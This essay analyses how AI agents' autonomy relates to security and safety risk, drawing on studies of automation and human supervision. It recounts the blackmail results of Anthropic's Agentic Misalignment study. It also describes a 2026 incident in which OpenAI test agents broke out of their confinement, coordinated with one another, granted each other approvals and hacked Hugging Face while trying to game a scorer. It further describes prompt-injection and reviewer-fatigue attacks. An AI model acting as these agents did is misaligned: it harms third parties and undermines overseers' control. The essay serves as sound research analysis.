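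In practice, more autonomy tends to bring wider permissions. A person who works alongside an assistant can paste in the one document it needs. If she wants it to work overnight, she has to give it access to the whole folder in advance, because she won't be there to supply what it needs. Mitchell and colleagues similarly note that an agent may need its user's contacts and calendar to act for her. Developers can limit this by granting access for one task at a time, but that takes effort, and a user in a hurry may connect everything.

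An agent that works alone for longer also reads more outside text, and attacks on current models seem to work better when they come through such text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low success rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher ones for those that arrived through tools and outside content. If the agent has long-term memory, an attacker's text may also stay there and affect later tasks.

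So Mitchell and colleagues are right about many agents as people set them up. But taking away a permission will often be the most effective remedy. If a shop makes its email agent ask for approval more often but still lets it read the whole customer database, the shop has dealt with the smaller part of the problem.

### The jump at level five

Mitchell and colleagues say that developers control an agent's code at the first four levels but not at the fifth. If risk depended only on this control, it would not rise from level one to level four and would then jump at level five. Elsewhere they describe a steady increase, so the jump needs its own evidence.

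CAISI's tests provide some support for a jump in risk. Staff gave the agent a command line, through which it can run almost any program, and planted an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The attack had a high success rate. An attacker who succeeds can run whatever they like on the user's computer, so the possible harms have no clear limit. An agent whose only tool is a calendar can't do anything comparable, even if an attacker misleads it.

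The jump seems to be in the damage a successful attack can do, though, rather than in how easily attackers gain control. In the 2026 competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 4.82% for agents that used a set of specific tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. If these rates held in general, the expected damage would still be higher for coding agents whenever a successful attack on them did more than about twice as much damage as one on the tool-using agents.

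How big the jump is depends on where developers put their limits. Withholding a bank-transfer tool doesn't stop a level-five refund agent, which can write its own, but the new program still needs a connection to the bank. If the shop blocks that connection outside the agent's workspace, the program fails no matter who wrote it. A developer who relies on the list of tools will see a large jump in risk at level five, and one who relies on well-built walls around the agent may see a small one. (Agents that find their own way through such walls, with no attacker involved, are a separate danger.)

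The remark also makes the first four levels look safer than they are. In CAISI's original scenarios, the agent worked with a fixed set of simulated tools, and attackers still succeeded up to 81% of the time. The tools did not have to be faulty, because an ordinary email function can send the wrong thing to the wrong person. When users combine tools from different companies, no single developer controls everything the agent can reach, even though people wrote all the code.

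### Delegated scope and its limits

Some supporters of agents accept these dangers and want to manage them by limiting agents' authority. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that people who are entitled to use an online service should normally be able to send an agent to use it on their behalf. They compare the agent to a web browser, as another tool through which the user exercises a right she already has. In their view, websites should not block such agents without good reason, and agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them.

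Pattison and colleagues respond to the case against fully autonomous agents. They agree that a web full of agents could give attackers more targets for fraud and prompt injection, but say they are not defending unlimited autonomy. Their agents would act within a scope the user has set, carry credentials that websites can check, and have duties of loyalty and care like those of a human representative. They propose to build on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without handing over a password.

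This disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues less than it first appears to, because an agent that can't exceed the limits its user set is semi-autonomous in their terms, and they never called for a ban on semi-autonomous agents. Limited scope would also improve security. If the shop's agent holds a credential that lets it refund up to £50 on orders from the past month, a hijacker can steal only what that credential allows, and the shop doesn't have to add any approval steps to get this protection.

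In practice, limits are often much looser. Pattison and colleagues themselves report that people already let agents control browsers that are logged in to their accounts, or give agents cookies, the small files websites use to recognize a logged-in user. An agent with a logged-in browser can do nearly anything the user could do on those sites, so someone who only wants it to check a bank balance may also have given it the power to move the money.

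Checking credentials doesn't solve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because a hijacked agent still has its genuine credentials. The bank can confirm that the agent belongs to a particular customer, but not that she wanted the payment it requested. If the payment is within the agent's scope, it looks the same as a legitimate one.

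Pattison and colleagues also rely on the law of agency, which defines when a representative has exceeded its authority. That may help establish afterwards who should bear a loss, but it doesn't restore a person's privacy once a stranger has read their messages.

Their proposal does allow a stronger safeguard. They would let websites restrict agents in proportion to concrete risks, and they accept safety test results as evidence of such risks. A bank could therefore cite measured hijacking rates and require its customers to confirm any large payment an agent requests. This requirement would apply even to customers who had given their agents access to everything.

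## Safety: actions that nobody authorised

A bank that makes its customers confirm large payments can stop a hijacked agent from emptying an account, unless the agent has another way to move the money. But an agent might find another way even with no attacker involved. Mitchell and colleagues count this as a risk to safety, the value that concerns them most because failures can kill people.

### Harmless steps and gaps in the rules

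Mitchell and colleagues give two main reasons to expect safety to fall as autonomy rises. First, steps that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. Second, people write guardrails for the actions they have thought of, and an agent can create processes that those guardrails don't cover.

Suppose the kitchenware shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to £50 and requires an employee's approval for anything larger. The shop owes a customer £120 for a broken mixer, and the agent pays her £40 three times. Every payment is within the limit, yet the agent has refunded £120 without approval. This customer was entitled to the money, but the agent could make the same three payments to someone who wasn't.

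The shop can close the gap by capping the total per customer, once it knows the gap is there. Finding gaps in advance is much harder. A router with four branches can do four things, and a developer can read through all of them. If an agent has ten functions and can take up to six steps, the number of possible sequences is

$$10 + 10^2 + 10^3 + 10^4 + 10^5 + 10^6 = 1{,}111{,}110$$

and that is before counting the amounts and names it fills in. Nearly all of these sequences are harmless or pointless, so the count says little about how likely harm is. But nobody can check them one by one. Developers have to write general rules, and some harmful sequences may satisfy every rule.

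Mitchell and colleagues compare this to instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps, such as getting more money or access. They also point out that an agent using the same screens and buttons as a person can delete files or spend money on a saved credit card without setting off any alarm.

The argument is a reason to expect risk to rise between level two and level four, where the number of possible sequences grows enormously. How much it rises depends on how often agents follow harmful sequences, which depends on why they take the steps they do.

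### Mistakes, forbidden means and conflicting goals

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the order database. It may have picked the wrong file by mistake while clearing out duplicate records. Or the shop may have told it to cut storage costs by Friday without touching the orders, and it deleted them because nothing else would save enough. In that case, the agent pursued the shop's goal by forbidden means. In a third case, the agent's goal conflicts with the shop's. It reads that the shop plans to replace it, and it deletes the records that the new system would need.

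The damage is the same each time, but the remedies differ. Li and colleagues distinguish categories of risk in a similar way and classify tool-use errors by their root cause, not by how they appear from outside.

Agents often make mistakes in tests. In ToolEmu, a 2024 test cited by Li and colleagues, even the safest agent failed in using its tools 23.9% of the time. Li and colleagues also describe a mistake that occurs in long runs. When the record of an agent's work gets too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". In real incidents, agents then took destructive actions that their users had ruled out. More autonomy adds risk here because a longer run needs more summaries. A developer could remove much of that risk by keeping such instructions out of the part the harness summarises.

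OpenAI gives an example of forbidden means in its technical report on the attack described below. During training, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time that way. It earned a reward because it had completed the task, and rewards make a model more likely to behave the same way again.

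Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, is the best-known controlled study of conflicting goals. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the agent's messages revealed that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In runs where the firm's plans did not clash with the agent's assigned goal and the agent did not face replacement, the models almost never blackmailed anyone. Instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

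The scenario left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do this. The study also doesn't show whether more autonomy increases the risk, because the agent could always send email without anyone's approval. Its results show only the effects of the conflict and the choice of model.

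### The attack on Hugging Face

In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face could cite no case of agents overriding the controls on them. Seventeen months later, agents did so in an incident that affected the company. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published on 26 August 2026.

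OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

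Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, which became a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

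On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. OpenAI says they ran their own commands on 41 of the servers, took private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until a week later. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

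According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale to the public.

The start of the affair closely matches the mechanism in the paper. OpenAI had given its agents access to the package store, so they did not have to break into anything when they first used it to exchange notes, during training in May. A note asking whether anyone has a missing file is harmless, but thousands of notes together undid the isolation that the tests relied on. OpenAI had no rule against the notes because it hadn't foreseen that agents would use the store to talk. The later steps fit less well. Breaking into another company's servers is unsafe on its own, so a guardrail that checked single actions could have caught it.

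### Why the agents did it

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But the published ExploitGym paper led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the check, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues.

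METR used an AI system to sort the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 joined during the busiest hour, and most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
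| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to fool, so they could have passed days earlier by handing in the flag.

OpenAI puts more weight on the second reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR concedes that the two motives are often hard to separate. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get the passing score OpenAI had set as their goal, so the attack was mostly a case of using forbidden means to pursue an assigned goal.

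Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models might not have considered the work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings support Carreira's account but not the suggestion that the agents didn't know better. One agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds. However, the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided not to take part, but this was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

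As the days passed, some agents also moved away from the goal OpenAI had given them. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," one wrote. This is closer to a conflict of goals, although OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and they may simply have kept doing so where they had no permission.

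The agents even developed approval steps. They posted requests to hold, vetoes and permissions to proceed, and often respected them. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do harm there. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Elsewhere, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. No person was involved in any of these approvals, and the agents giving permission had the same goal as the agents requesting it, so the number of approvals could make the agents seem more closely controlled than they were.

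METR acknowledges the limits of its work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors, and METR suspected that they described the attackers too charitably. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

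According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should examine, among other things, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's own investigation covered neither question. The second is still open, but OpenAI has partly answered the first. It reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent as training went on.

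### How much autonomy had to do with it

Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an experiment that ran the same model on the same tasks with and without a person approving its actions. OpenAI does report how the agents' behaviour varied with the amount of work they could do, task difficulty and the software around the model.

OpenAI varied how much room agents had to reason before they had to finish, and agents with more room were more likely to join the message board. This is some of the best evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim, because an agent that can work longer without a person stepping in has more autonomy in a fairly ordinary sense.

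As with errors in a long task, the total risk grows with time even if the risk per hour stays the same, so the agents didn't necessarily become more dangerous as they went on. If the hourly risk is constant, ten agents working ten hours each would be about as dangerous as one working for 100 hours, but the one long run is worse if the hourly risk goes up when an agent is stuck.

The difficulty of the task mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which is 22% of them. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

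$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

People also give agents impossible tasks outside tests. For example, the shop's agent has no permitted way to refund the customer whose card has expired. An agent that can report this and stop has little reason to look for another route. If the shop scores its agents only on completed refunds, it repeats one of the mistakes in OpenAI's test. Letting an agent give up may prevent more harm than having an employee approve each of its steps, and it takes much less of the employee's time.

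After the attack, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary runs, replacing the simple instructions used for research models with the instructions and harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming product, could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of what it had been. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its customers are safer than its test systems were, and it gives one figure for the instructions and harness together, so it's unclear whether the agents also had less autonomy. But even a tenfold reduction would mean that a developer can change the risk a lot without changing the model.

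### What one incident can show

The attack shows that agents can, without an attacker's help, override the controls people put on them. This is half of the premise that had the least evidence in the reconstruction of the argument against full autonomy. The other half, which covers deaths and other extreme harms, still has little evidence, because nobody died in this attack.

The attack also creates a difficulty for the recommendation. OpenAI meant to confine its agents, and they became fully autonomous in the strict sense, able to run code beyond predefined constraints, when they got out. A rule against developing fully autonomous agents might therefore not have stopped these tests. To do so, it would have to cover agents whose confinement might fail and set a standard for how likely failure has to be.

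Calculating a rate from the incident is much harder, because it isn't clear which total to divide by. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board. OpenAI has kept the exact number of agents it launched confidential. If it launched 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of the total, and if it launched 50,000, they were 1.4%.

These percentages do not measure the chance that a single agent, working alone for an ordinary company, would attack somebody. The agents followed each other, so statistically the 700 are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. One agent found the credentials and posted them, another reproduced the first successful exploit, and then hundreds joined. If the first agent had found nothing, there might have been no attackers.

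One event supports only a very rough estimate of how often attacks like this happen. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same amount of testing runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the top is more than 200 times the bottom. That range would be too narrow if some attacks go unnoticed, or if people only study the periods in which one happened.

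A company that runs many copies of an agent may also be adding risk without making any of them more autonomous. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone, even with much more time. The five-level scale rates each agent separately, so an agent would get the same level whether it worked alone or with 1,199 others helping it. Li and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can predict such group effects from tests of single agents.

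### Tests are not ordinary use

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that needed impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages that drew other agents in. If so, the rate in the tests would be far too high for ordinary use. An invented example shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. Suppose an agent goes out of bounds on 1% of impossible tasks and 0.01% of possible ones:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Out-of-bounds actions per 10,000 tasks |
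|---|---|
| 22%, the unsolved share of ExploitGym | 23 |
| 1%, perhaps a well-run shop | 2 |

The agent is equally autonomous in both rows, but the first rate is more than ten times the second.

However, the behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. The first attempt that OpenAI traced, on 8 May, came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. The task depended on linked files that the agent couldn't open, so it tried to break into the package store to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file of protein data left the first note asking others for help. These tasks are much closer to what companies use agents for. Both incidents happened during training, which rewards persistence, so they may still overstate the problem, but hacking exercises alone don't explain the whole episode.

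Tests with a known number of runs are more informative than incidents because they also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a tester runs an agent 120 times and finds 18 unauthorised actions, spread over 10 of the runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 15%. It is better to count runs than actions, because an agent that has taken one unauthorised action may take more in the same run, and counting all 18 would make the problem look almost twice as common. To show how much autonomy contributed, the tester would also need a second group of runs in which a person had more control.

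### When the model and its autonomy change together

Every model had the same freedom to act in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, yet Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5.

So the risk can change a great deal with the model, even when autonomy stays the same. Companies tend to give agents more autonomy when better models arrive, which makes it hard to tell from the history of agents how much autonomy itself affects risk.

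Suppose a company upgrades its model and stops approving the agent's actions in the same month. Harmful actions rise from 1 to 8 per 10,000 tasks. At least two explanations fit:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | Mostly the model | Entirely the autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, person approves | 1 | 1 |
| Old model, agent works alone | 2 | 8 |
| New model, person approves | 4 | 1 |
| New model, agent works alone | 8 | 8 |

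The company has seen only the first and last rows, which are the same in both columns, but the right response depends on the rows it hasn't seen. If the cause is mostly the model, bringing back approvals cuts the harm only from 8 to 4, while going back to the old model cuts it to 2. If the cause is entirely the autonomy, bringing back approvals cuts the harm to 1, and going back to the old model leaves it at 8.

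The mix-up can also hide a real effect of autonomy. In simulated customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones. If a company adopts a new model that halves the harm and also removes approvals, which doubles it, the total does not change. The company might then conclude that the approvals were useless.

Testing all four combinations solves this problem, and it takes few runs when unauthorised actions are common. To tell rates of 10% and 30% apart, a tester needs about 60 runs in each group (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). A shop would be more likely to face rates as low as 1 and 2 in 10,000, and by the same calculation, telling those apart takes about 235,000 runs in each group.

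## What human supervision catches and misses

An approval step protects people only if the person giving approval refuses harmful actions. Suppose an employee at the kitchenware shop catches a share $c$ of the agent's harmful actions before they take effect. If the shop stops asking her and changes nothing else, the harm that gets through grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

The harm goes up tenfold if she had been catching 90% of harmful actions, and by about 11% if she had been catching 10%. Mitchell and colleagues treat the control that users give up as lost protection, so their argument depends heavily on how large $c$ is in practice. Researchers have studied this in control rooms and cockpits for decades, and in 2026 several groups measured it for AI agents.

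### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate such plants partly because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people all the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate.

Skills fade without practice, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again after years of watching a computer do it. Operators take over when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned before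 automation, which later operators could not be expected to have.

Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and drivers of partly automated cars have a similar problem. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

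If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can check only whether a decision looks acceptable, not whether it is correct. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this situation "an impossible task".

The more reliable a machine is, the less practised and attentive its supervisor is likely to be. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on the real plant or a simulator, and machines whose failures are obvious. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to act. She argues from other people's experiments and does not estimate how much protection each step of automation removes.

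Bainbridge's operator watches a screen on which almost nothing happens, while a person supervising an AI agent may have to answer a request every minute. But nearly all of these requests are harmless, so the supervisor is also looking for a rare event, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought than copying down a number.

### Where along the scale the losses appear

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, the human-factors term for how much of a task a machine performs. The researchers divided tasks into four stages. In a hospital, a machine might alert staff to abnormal symptoms, work out a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an automated pump. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

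Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations. These run from −1, where a measure always falls as automation rises, to 1, where the measure always rises with automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
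| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and awareness were only borderline significant. Awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

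The losses were largest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with normal performance was +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The second figure is fragile because only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Still, a plausible explanation for the losses is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose the actions themselves, but not when they watch a machine choose.

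If the same is true of agents, people would lose much of their readiness to step in well before full autonomy, when the system moves from analysing information to choosing actions. A level-one system only summarises a complaint, while a level-three system chooses the refund. An employee who approves that refund would be affected too, because she is judging the system's choice.

The lumberjack effect doesn't mean that total risk rises with automation. Suppose more automation saves $b$ per task when it works and costs an extra $d$ when it fails, and it fails on a share $q$ of tasks. Risk falls as long as

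$$q < \frac{b}{b+d}$$

If more automation saves £1 when it works and costs an extra £49 when it fails, it is safer as long as it fails on fewer than 2% of tasks. We can't estimate $b$ or $d$ from the meta-analysis, because ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size. The experiments also often measured "performance" as speed or accuracy at a laboratory task, not as harm to anyone.

### The dispute about expert operators

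Most participants in these experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. These results fit Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier argument that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so simple experiments are a poor guide to them.

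Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures never did, and working software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

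The point about the valve is the strongest, and it matters for agents. If the shop's payment company has an outage, a highly automated agent that is working well may help the staff cope. But Mitchell and colleagues worry about the agent itself going wrong, which the nuclear experiment didn't test. The reply doesn't show that experts suffer from the lumberjack effect either, and Wickens and colleagues say the question is still open. An experienced accountant checking an agent's payments may keep track of them much better than a student would.

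### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The rest is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Claude. Anthropic could not link these actions into complete runs.

The median unsupervised run in Claude Code, from when the agent started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

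Users changed how they supervised as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That may be right, but Anthropic also mentions less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Claude Code also requires approvals unless the user changes the settings, so some of the difference may exist because some users haven't found the setting.

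Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they correct or add to the agent's work in about 3% of turns. Anthropic's data doesn't show how many errors they missed, because it covers only the times users interrupted.

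An interruption also comes later than an approval, so it can stop an agent halfway through a task but can't undo the step the agent has just taken. With code this often doesn't matter, since programmers can restore an earlier version. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its larger sample, though still about 8,000 of them, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

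### Why autonomous agents can look safe

Anthropic also had Claude score each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning how much harm the action could do if it went wrong. Few groups of actions scored high on both. Agents that routinely checked whether computer systems were running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Agents that planted hidden ways to steal access keys had the highest listed risk, 6.0, and also scored 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

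Sensible people give AI agents more autonomy where little can go wrong. This selection effect can hide the harm that autonomy does, so this evidence doesn't show that autonomy and risk are unrelated.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 delivery questions and 10,000 refunds. A wrong answer about a delivery costs £1 and a wrong refund costs £100. With an employee checking, 1% of either kind go wrong. When the agent works alone, 3% do. The shop lets the agent answer most delivery questions alone but hardly any refunds:

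| | Delivery questions | Refunds | Total loss | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | 9,000 | 100 | £570 | 6p |
| Employee checks | 1,000 | 9,900 | £9,910 | 91p |

In these records, the loss per task is about 15 times as high when an employee checks the task. But the example assumes that removing the employee triples the loss on every kind of task. If the shop relied on its records and let the agent do everything alone, its total loss would rise from £10,480 to £30,300.

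A fair comparison would take tasks of the same kind and choose at random which ones a person supervises. Anthropic's data don't allow this comparison, and the company doesn't claim they show that autonomy is safe. The scores also measure potential harm, so they don't show whether autonomous agents actually did more damage. They do show that, in early 2026, users had mostly kept highly autonomous agents away from work that could hurt people. Anthropic expects agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common.

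### Approval fatigue

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approvals with a classifier as the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. The classifier is a program that judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

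An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show how well reviewers catch harmful requests. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To find out what people miss, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many are approved.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By the formula above, removing a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions increases the harm by 16%, and removing one who catches 5% increases it by 5%.

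The results call for caution, partly because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify a change that made the product more convenient. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop over a session, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

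The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Keeping the testers as well would have helped very little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

In this real case, an agent became more autonomous and more of its dangerous actions were stopped. The improvement came from a better check, as it did in the invented shop that reviewed only flagged actions. A developer who removed approvals without replacing them would go from catching 13.6% to catching none. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is hard to reconcile with its own results unless people look much harder when they know the stakes are high.

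Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and cautious users may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work.

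### When people do better, and when fewer requests don't help

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, another relied on an automated reviewer, and another set rules in advance for things like spending money and deleting files.

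Yan's figures imply that people who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. This may be because bad actions were so common. Excessive actions made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions and had judged some examples just beforehand. If people who approve each action typically do as well as Yan's participants, removing the approval step would multiply the harm by 2.5.

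The participants who set standing rules did worst, blocking only about 40% of the excessive actions. Fatigue alone doesn't seem to explain this, because their rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

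Outside experiments, people often switch off approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request gave too little information; for example, it might show a program's name but not what the program would do to the user's files. Some cases involved both problems. These reports describe only mishaps, so they can't show how often switching off approvals ends badly.

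Past approvals are also weak evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Some tools let one click approve similar actions for the rest of a session, so a tired user can approve later actions without reviewing them.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

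### Errors that give no sign

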